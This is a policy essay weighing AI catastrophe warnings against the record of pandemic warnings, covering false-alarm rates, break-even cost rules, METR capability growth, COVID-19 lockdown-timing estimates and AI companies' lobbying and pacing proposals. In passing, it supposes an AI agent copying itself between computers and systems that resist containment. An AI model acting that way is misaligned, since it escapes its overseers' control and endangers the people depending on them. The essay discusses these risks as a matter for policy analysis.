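Suppose officials issue 100 serious warnings. Ten come true, and two other disasters strike without warning. Officials then warned of 83% of the disasters, but only 10% of their warnings came true. Someone who looks only at the first figure would conclude that ignoring warnings is reckless, and someone who looks only at the second that officials constantly raise false alarms. Both figures are correct, but people hold inquiries and write books about the twelve disasters, and almost nobody goes back to the 90 warnings that didn't come true.

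This problem affects the pandemic warnings less than most, since the 3% estimate came from counting and would have been just as reasonable if there had been no pandemic in 2020. The problem is worse for people who argue from striking examples. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in September 2026 that the biggest disasters he had covered, including COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, shared a failure of imagination. He may be right, but he chose the cases because they were disasters, and a reporter who had covered dangers that never materialized might have concluded that people imagine too much.

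Sceptics instead select warnings that proved wrong. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists respected people who predicted catastrophes that never came. After the First World War a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* has a similar list, which includes famine and overpopulation, and claims that every panic on it proved wrong.

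One of the examples from CSIS weakens its argument. In 2019 somebody predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, and CSIS counts this as a failed alarm because COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. The World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths is more than twice as high, which puts the forecast closer to the actual toll. A government that had acted on the warning in 2019 would have been very glad it did. Whether a warning "came true" depends on which part one checks, and this one was right about the type of hazard and the timing but overestimated the scale.

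Lists of failed extinction predictions are also weak evidence, because nobody would be around to record one that came true. The lists would look the same whether such predictions were usually foolish or were reasonable and happened not to come true. This problem doesn't apply to forecasts of famine or world war, which people would have survived to count. But even there, one failed forecast doesn't show that the warning was wrong, since a danger with a 10% chance of occurring should fail to occur nine times out of ten.

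### What false alarms cost

In February 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme. The virus had never spread beyond the base. The vaccine seemed to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, for every 100,000 people who had it.

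In Britain, the 2009 swine flu pandemic caused only a tiny fraction of the 65,000 deaths the government was planning for that summer. Many people thought officials had overreacted, and the government later cut its target for antiviral stocks. It may have had other reasons for the cut, but a false alarm can plausibly weaken preparations for the next real threat.

Most of the harm in 1976 came from the decision to start vaccinating people before the virus had spread. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited. If the virus never spread, they would have wasted some money but hurt nobody. Preparing was sensible given what they knew, but vaccinating so early was much harder to defend. AI policy involves similar choices. An emergency exercise for a runaway AI agent costs little if the agent never appears. A halt to AI development would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out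 to be imaginary, including any delay to medical discoveries.

### The argument in September 2026

Krakovna uses the pandemic as an example of governments doing too little, while Lind (2026) uses it as an example of the opposite mistake. His title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, equates Covid with panic, and his subtitle warns that rushed regulation is bad regulation. His main argument, however, is that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He argues that people who want a comprehensive new regime mistakenly treat AI as one thing, when it is a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence.

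Lind is reassured that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who agree on little, had both said that existing law applies to AI. But in the post he quotes, Khan also says that new efforts "can and must" go ahead alongside enforcement, so she supports his position less than he suggests. He makes a good point that there is no single AI, and the British government takes much the same view, asking the owner of every hazard to consider how AI affects it. His argument is weakest for loss of control, because courts mostly act after the damage is done, and a lawsuit is little use if the damage is irreversible or exceeds what the company responsible can pay.

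In *Regulate or die!*, Mark Honigsbaum (2026), who writes about epidemics, likened the warnings about superintelligence to the concerns about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make dangerous pathogens more dangerous to study them. He also asked whether the prophecies of doom were overblown, and noted that experts' estimates run from 1% to 50%. His comparison is closer than the one with natural pandemics in one important way. The danger comes from what a fairly small number of people decide to do in laboratories, so a long record of natural outbreaks would not reveal it.

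Some sceptics reject the extreme forecasts but still want action. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismissed extinction by 2030 as a fantasy, but said that AI was already causing harm and that many of its other risks were real. This position is fairly common, and it shows that resolving the dispute over extinction would settle little about what governments should do.

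Friedman accepted that he might be wrong, but he would rather be remembered for crying wolf when no wolf came than for being eaten by one. He wanted the US and China to defend critical infrastructure together, and then to agree on guardrails to stop AI systems from creating catastrophic cyber, biological, nuclear or financial risks on their own.

Friedman's preference makes sense if a false alarm does much less harm than a missed disaster. In the fable, though, the villagers ignore the real wolf because of the earlier false alarms, and Friedman leaves out this harm. It is a reason to attach alarms to modest requests. His first request, shared defence of water systems and power grids, would be worth having against ordinary hackers too. He also supports a wholesale slowdown "until we are sure we can control it", which needs a much stronger case.

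### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

All of these writers are implicitly comparing the cost of acting with the cost of being wrong. The simplest version of the comparison is to act when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster, *L* is the loss that the preparation would avert if the disaster came, and *C* is what the preparation costs each year. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion a year and would avert £30 billion of losses. It pays for itself when *p* is above 1/30, or about 3.3% a year. A warning can therefore be probably false and still be worth acting on. In the example with 100 warnings, if each warning called for £1 billion of preparation and each disaster it anticipated would have cost £30 billion more without it, heeding them all would cost £100 billion and save £300 billion, although 90 of the preparations would have been for nothing.

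*L* includes only the loss that preparation prevents, so if the £1 billion programme has a one in three chance of working, the break-even probability triples to 10%. For AI, the chance that preparation works may be as uncertain as the probability of the loss, since nobody has yet had to contain a system that resists control.

Suppose one adviser puts the chance at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. For a programme that would avert £30 billion of losses, the expected saving is £0.3 billion a year if the first adviser is right and £3 billion if the second is.

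| Yearly cost | Break-even chance | If the true chance is 1% a year | If the true chance is 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £0.1 billion | 0.33% | worth doing | worth doing |
| £1 billion | 3.3% | not worth doing | worth doing |
| £5 billion | 16.7% | not worth doing | not worth doing |

The two advisers disagree only about programmes that cost between £0.3 billion and £3 billion. Both would go ahead with a cheaper programme and reject a more expensive one. A government can therefore do quite a lot through cheaper programmes before it settles which adviser is right.

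Within the range, the minister must decide how far to trust each adviser. If the minister trusts them equally, the average chance is 5.5%, the expected saving is £1.65 billion, and the £1 billion programme is worth doing. It stays worth doing as long as the minister gives the alarmed adviser at least a 26% chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about bias matter here, because a minister who accepted them might put that chance well below 26%.

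Averages of this kind can also mislead because, as Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about the future of AI, a few high estimates dominate the mean when estimates span several orders of magnitude. His own best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. Combining the two advisers' figures with a geometric mean, which high values influence less, gives √(1% × 10%), or 3.2%, and the £1 billion programme narrowly fails. The ordinary average is still the right one for a decision about expected losses, because the losses would be ten times as likely if the alarmed adviser were right. But a minister should know that the case for the programme then rests almost wholly on that adviser's estimate.

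The Delphi study's estimates, though uncertain, allow a rough calculation. The experts thought pragmatic precautions would cut the five-year chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. Even if each such catastrophe caused only a $100 billion loss, the smallest purely financial loss that counted, the precautions would prevent an expected loss of about $10 billion over five years, or $2 billion a year. If the experts overstated the effect tenfold, the precautions would still justify spending about $200 million a year worldwide.

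The rule is a poor guide when the loss is enormous. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, any probability above zero seems to justify any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. The register has the opposite problem, because its likelihood scores can make an enormous risk look minor. If the tournament's median estimates for extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, the AI experts' 3% would come to just under 0.2% in any five-year period, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.02%. Both are above the NSRA's reported minimum likelihood, and both would score 1, the lowest mark. Yet on the superforecasters' figure, the expected toll in Britain would be about 3,300 deaths a year. Even if ministers don't take that number literally, a low score is a poor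 reason to ignore a risk of this size.

Governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for good evidence, they may have no time left to use it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) say that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They assert this more than they demonstrate it, and the claim is much more plausible for an emergency plan than for a ban.

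Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to delay part of the decision. Governments would pass rules now that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities, and that relax if progress slows. The larger costs would then arise only once there was better evidence of danger, so people whose estimates of the probability differ tenfold today could still agree on the trigger. The arrangement depends on good tests, however, and Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so a system could pass the threshold some time before anyone noticed.

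## How fast the risk changes

People who compare AI with COVID-19 often point out that both move fast, but they can mean either how fast the hazard changes in the years before any disaster or how fast harm spreads once a disaster begins. The faster AI changes, the harder it is for anyone to notice when it has reached a capability that is supposed to trigger a rule.

Pandemic risk changed slowly. British officials used the same figure of 750,000 influenza deaths in 2008 and 2016, and it was about as good an estimate in 2016 as it had been in 2008. Marani and colleagues thought the yearly chance of a severe pandemic could triple in the coming decades. If that took 30 years, the chance would rise by about 6% in 18 months, too little to matter to a planner. But outbreaks spread very fast, and in March 2020, COVID-19 cases in England were doubling in less than four days.

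The hazard from AI changes quickly, but nobody has measured how fast the harm would spread, which probably depends on the kind of harm. Job losses might build up over years, whereas an AI agent that copied itself between computers could spread in hours. But people can disconnect a computer faster than they can find and isolate a patient.

### From one register to the next

The UK government published one register on 16 January 2025 and the next on 14 July 2026, almost 18 months later. Estimating how much AI changed in between requires a measure of its progress. The best known comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

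METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and finds the point where that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the agent's *time horizon*. A two-hour horizon means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean the agent can work alone for two hours, and the agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

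*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

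Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over the 18 months between registers, it grows about 23-fold (2^4.5) if it doubles every four months, and about sixfold (2^2.57) if it doubles every seven.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in 18 months | Growth in four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3-fold | 6-fold | 116-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold | 4,096-fold |
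| 89 days | 17-fold | 71-fold | about 87,000-fold |

The last column is relevant because the government's main entry on AI is in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which may not get a new edition until 2029, four years after the first. Nobody should expect these trends to continue unchanged for that long. But an official writing an entry in 2025 that had to stay accurate until 2029 could not have known whether to plan for a hundredfold change or a far larger one.

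Officials can revise the classified assessment between editions, so ministers can get new information without waiting 18 months. Businesses and voluntary organisations that use the public register have to wait for the next edition, unless they follow AI themselves.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The 23-fold figure is an extrapolation, and METR's data cover only part of the period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the 2025 register, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months, so the four-month rate looks closer to what happened in 2025 than the seven-month one. Both horizon estimates predate a correction METR made in March 2026, and the one for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under three hours to just over twelve.

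The measurements become less reliable as the systems improve. In May 2026, two months before the new register came out, METR added a warning that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable because too few of its tasks are that hard. A 23-fold increase from 60 minutes would be 23 hours, too long for METR to have measured reliably. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

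The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, a computer can score the results, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or its staff. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. It also found that time horizons grew at similar exponential rates in other fields but differed greatly in length, so a system with a horizon of several hours in software may have one of a few minutes in another field.

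More importantly, there is no good reason to think that risk grows in proportion to the time horizon. Suppose that in January 2025 the chance of some AI disaster within five years was 0.1%, which scores 1 on the register's likelihood scale. With proportional growth, a sixfold rise in the time horizon would take the chance to 0.6%, a score of 2, and a 23-fold rise would take it to 2.3%, a score of 3. But if the dangerous task takes a skilled person 200 hours, a system that improves from one hour to 20 may still be unable to do it, and the risk would barely change. A few more doublings could then change it a great deal. The risk also depends on who can use the system, how well its safeguards work and whether defenders have improved as fast as attackers.

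The calculation shows that an assessment of what AI can do goes out of date much sooner than an assessment of influenza, and that officials who keep using an old AI assessment are making a bigger assumption than they did with pandemics. It can't show that AI was 23 times as dangerous in July 2026.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The best British evidence on the second speed comes from Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in November 2025. It covers political decisions made during the pandemic by the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The report summed up their response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". By then, all four governments knew that as many as four in five people would catch the virus in the worst case officials were planning for.

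According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, ministers could not see how far the virus had spread because testing was limited and surveillance was weak, and the health department's misleading assurances about Britain's readiness made things worse. The BBC reported the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March, but that scientific experts did not advise abandoning it because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated.

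The UK government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. By the time of the lockdown, scientific advisers estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and that London's intensive care units would be full within ten days, according to a passage of the report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025). At that rate, a week's delay multiplies cases by 3.4 to 5.

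Hallett thought that if governments had introduced the milder restrictions earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. She did not conclude that governments should generally lock down sooner. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's announcement of the report, she also rejected the criticism that the lockdown was wrong, saying that by 23 March the governments had left themselves no alternative.

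These findings are mostly about the response, but poor preparation contributed to the delay because Britain had not built the testing system it needed to track the outbreak.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They simulated how the virus spread between age groups and in care homes, and what happened to hospital patients. They adjusted the model until it matched the deaths, hospital admissions and test results in seven regions, then moved the lockdown date and ran the simulation again.

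With the lockdown a week earlier, the estimated death toll fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), so an earlier lockdown could have avoided about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. With the lockdown a week later, the estimate rose to 132,800. Waiting another week added more than three times as many deaths as acting a week sooner avoided, as expected when cases grow exponentially.

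The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the 48% reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* called this overconfident. The regulator also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, who had given the Inquiry the figure, that the model had moved the voluntary restrictions of 16 March a week earlier, as well as the lockdown. A reader of the summary would have assumed that only the lockdown moved, a change that would presumably have saved fewer lives. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the wording was too definitive but maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

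Some statisticians think the model cannot support the estimate at all. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model and found that the answer depended heavily on Knock and colleagues' assumption that the trend in transmission could change only at 12 chosen dates, which matched government announcements or measures. If people had started to avoid each other on some other date, the model could easily attribute the effect to the wrong measure. Wood and Wit instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data, and found that infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died if the lockdown had started on a different date. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, had used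 death records to reach a similar result for fatal infections.

Wood and Wit added that lockdowns may still have had an effect. If they are right, the voluntary measures deserve much of the credit, which weakens the case for an earlier lockdown but not for acting earlier.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) got a larger number from a simpler model in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They fitted growth rates directly to confirmed cases, without modelling the details of infection. Cases at first grew about 1.21-fold a day, doubling every 3.6 days. The daily factor fell to 1.06 after the voluntary measures and 0.96 after the lockdown. In the model, introducing both sets of measures a week earlier led to about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. This gives some support to Knock and colleagues, but Arnold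 and colleagues also attributed each change in growth to a government measure, so this does not answer Wood and Wit's objection.

An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) rejected the 23,000 figure. It cited a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. But comparisons between countries can mislead, because governments facing worse outbreaks may lock down sooner, which would make early lockdowns look less effective than they were. Acting a week earlier would probably have saved many lives in England, though the number is uncertain by more than ten thousand.

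### Clark's lecture at Oxford

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark drew on this second failure in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. NDTV (2026) reported that he compared a failure to prepare for AI with the failure to prepare for pandemics such as COVID-19. In the lightly edited text he published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he instead warned that if people stand by while AI systems multiply, they will be "forced into reactivity", as societies were by "acting too late in the face of the COVID exponential".

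That claim is about responding late. It contains nothing about registers, stockpiles or neglected warnings, so it should not count as another expert endorsement of the argument about preparation. The press's mistake is understandable, because most of the lecture is about planning ahead. Clark described how Anthropic was reorganising its work before more advanced systems arrived, and complained that much of the rest of the world was in denial about what AI could already do. He also said a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good if it were possible.

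The comparison mixes growth in harm with growth in capability. In March 2020 the number of infected people grew exponentially, so every doubling meant about twice as much harm. Clark describes exponential growth in what AI can do. He illustrated it with an index that combines more than 40 tests of AI systems, and he expects the same growth to bring scientific discoveries and great wealth as well as danger. A government that "acts late" on such a trend may miss some benefits, suffer some harm or lose nothing, depending on what the systems are used for.

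The analogy describes how people notice a growing risk better than it describes the harm itself. People are bad at judging exponential growth while the numbers are still small, and with both pandemics and AI they may not pay attention until the change is obvious. Clark made predictions that people can check. He expects that by November 2026 AI will be good enough at biology to affect both scientific progress and the spread of bioweapons, and that by December 2028 AI systems will design their own successors.

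### Whether fast progress helps governments

Rapid change may also make governments less likely to neglect a risk. The pandemic risk was steady, so British ministers had no news of it from one year to the next. AI companies release stronger systems every few months, and voters use them. Each release reminds governments of the subject and gives them another chance to correct a policy that isn't working. This visibility is probably partly why governments have created testing institutes and laws since 2023.

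Shah is also partly right that a two-month delay is more serious for a virus than for AI. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 40% in two months. But governments often take much longer. Labour still had no bill on the most powerful models 27 months after promising binding rules. In that time capability would have grown about 14-fold at the slower rate and more than 100-fold at the faster one.

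The later waves of COVID-19 gave British governments repeated chances to improve, and they did, after about a year and several serious mistakes. In autumn 2020 they had better data, more testing and ample warning of a second wave, but most still acted too late, which Hallett called "inexcusable". Scotland did better by imposing strict local measures quickly, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. When the Delta variant emerged in March 2021, all four governments had learned enough to delay lifting restrictions while more people got vaccinated.

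Governments mostly learned how to handle what had already happened to them. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant that escaped immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but no government had a detailed plan for one when Omicron arrived in late 2021. Although Omicron was milder than earlier variants, more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

If governments also need about a year to learn from an AI failure, AI systems could have a time horizon eight times as long by the time governments apply the lesson. A rule based on what last year's systems could not do may then be useless. Some lessons would still apply, especially if Shah is right that the causes of misalignment stay much the same. For example, a hospital that has practised working without its computers will be better off whichever system attacks them.

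The counter-argument is therefore strongest for frequent harms that countries can recover from, such as AI-assisted fraud and most cyber attacks, because fast progress is likely to get a government's attention and give it several chances to respond. The counter-argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a government might not get a second chance.

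## An industry with a stake in the outcome

AI companies remind governments of the risk every time they release a stronger system, but they also earn their revenue from those systems, whereas no company sells pandemics. This is a reason to expect even more neglect than before 2020. Officials who warned about influenza mostly faced indifference, but those who warn about AI may also face opposition from companies with a great deal of money to lose.

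Many people had money or careers at stake in pandemic policy, but nearly all of them stood to gain or lose from how governments responded to a disease. An airline, for example, loses money when a government closes a border, but it doesn't create the disease. AI companies have a stake in the government's response too, but they also make the systems that worry the government.

### Who had a stake in pandemic policy

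In June 2020 British Airways, easyJet and Ryanair went to court to challenge Britain's 14-day quarantine for people arriving from abroad. The quarantine was a response to a pandemic already under way. Travel companies had much less reason to oppose preparing for one, since stockpiling masks doesn't disrupt flights.

Drug companies had a reason to support pandemic preparation. The National Audit Office found that the British government had spent £424 million on Tamiflu by 2013. The government bought much of its main stockpile before outsiders could properly check the evidence for the drug. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, tried for several years to get the full trial reports from the manufacturer, Roche. After getting them, they concluded in 2014 that Tamiflu shortened flu symptoms in adults by less than a day. Other researchers still think it saves lives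 in severe cases.

The closest parallel to AI is research on dangerous pathogens. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Some virologists objected that the work was safe enough and useful for surveillance and vaccines, and the government lifted the pause in 2017. The people resisting limits were doing the work that might cause the harm, but they were defending research grants, which are far smaller than an AI company's revenue.

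Interested parties can affect what follows a warning, and AI companies have done so by opposing action, influencing its form, and controlling the evidence behind the warning.

### Money for and against regulation

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, each company's highest quarterly total on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the combined total at $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the discrepancy to different accounting methods. Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Companies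 also lobby for benefits such as help with data centres, so not all of this money was spent opposing regulation.

They and their investors spent far more on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, opposes most AI regulation. Super PACs are funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors gave $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. They include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

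The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the group's multimillion-dollar campaign against him and an affiliate's $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws. Meta set up two super PACs of its own and pledged "tens of millions" through one of them.

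Bores lost his primary in June 2026 by 35% to 39%. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, but a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The side with more money lost, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race, though it could still have frightened other legislators.

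NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a group that supports stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million over the whole election, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's super PAC raised. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record is weak evidence of its influence.

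The industry therefore has no single position, and one of its largest companies is paying for the campaign to regulate it. Before 2020, nobody spent money on this scale to elect supporters of pandemic preparedness.

However, equal spending doesn't give both sides equal influence, because a federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and opponents can block it at any stage. Some of the delay is unrelated to donations. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, many senior Democrats said privately that they would rather wait for the next Congress, which they expected to control, before proposing a law on frontier AI.

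Public opinion works against the companies. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, then cut back sharply as this hostility became clear. But voters do not yet count AI among the issues that decide their vote, so companies could still win on technical questions that few voters follow, such as who audits a model.

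### Support for some rules

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

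SB 813 requires little of OpenAI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But if someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, so a voluntary audit might reduce what the company has to pay. A weak law can be strengthened later, though. Nine days later, the governor asked for advice on placing approved assessors inside AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch".

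In April OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The bill would also lapse if Congress passed an overlapping national law. Liability is one of the few policies that would make a company pay in proportion to the damage it causes, so OpenAI's support for the bill is better evidence of what it wants to avoid than its support for voluntary audits.

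In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described the company's general approach as "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and Congress later turns them into a national standard. He warned states against "mission creep" into highly technical reviews and national security decisions, which he thinks federal experts should handle. This division of labour is reasonable if the federal government does that work, but otherwise nobody will do it.

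OpenAI's proposed federal framework has a similar problem with definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are no agreed ways to test for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and that a federal body would develop them later with the companies it measures. The framework also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. Government testers probably need help from the companies' engineers, but a company that helps write the test can influence how easily its own models pass.

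### Companies hold the evidence

Once a virus infects people, scientists in many countries can take samples and study it. Nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. Cochrane similarly depended on Roche for Tamiflu trial data, but governments did not need Roche to find out whether there was an influenza pandemic.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on what companies disclose about themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An opinion piece in The Progressive noted that twelve frontier companies published voluntary safety frameworks in 2025 without public input, and that companies in California have 15 days to report a catastrophe.

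Employees could tell outsiders what the companies leave out, but in 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. They asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). California's SB 53 has since given whistleblowers some protection.

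AI companies' control of the evidence could make official warnings too mild or too alarming. A company might hide a dangerous result to avoid regulation, or exaggerate one to impress investors, and officials would have trouble telling which had happened. This is another reason to doubt that AI warnings deserve as much credence as the influenza estimate.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

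Industries with a dangerous product usually deny the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI companies have often warned about the dangers of theirs, and in 2026 their warnings became much more specific.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models need. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

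Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) explains why companies tend to resist such fixed commitments. A published trigger takes discretion away from managers, who may want it when a competitor is catching up. A company that slows down also bears the losses alone but shares the benefit with everyone. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies don't know where their threshold is either. The automatic triggers that Bengio and colleagues proposed would therefore probably have to be required by law, because companies have good reasons to abandon voluntary ones.

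On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for help building tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

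OpenAI went further on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, and asked Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for now. OpenAI also wanted a duty to tell other organisations when its models breached their security, which would recently have applied to OpenAI itself.

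Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities because safety work is falling behind, and that commercial incentives can create a "race to the bottom". He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees
- coordination between companies in democratic countries
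- international coordination that would eventually include authoritarian governments

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Amodei wanted exemptions from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate their pace, but Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of organisations to control AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

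### Why a company would warn about its own product

The companies may mean what they say. They may also be advertising, since a product that could endanger civilisation sounds powerful, or they may want rules that hurt their competitors.

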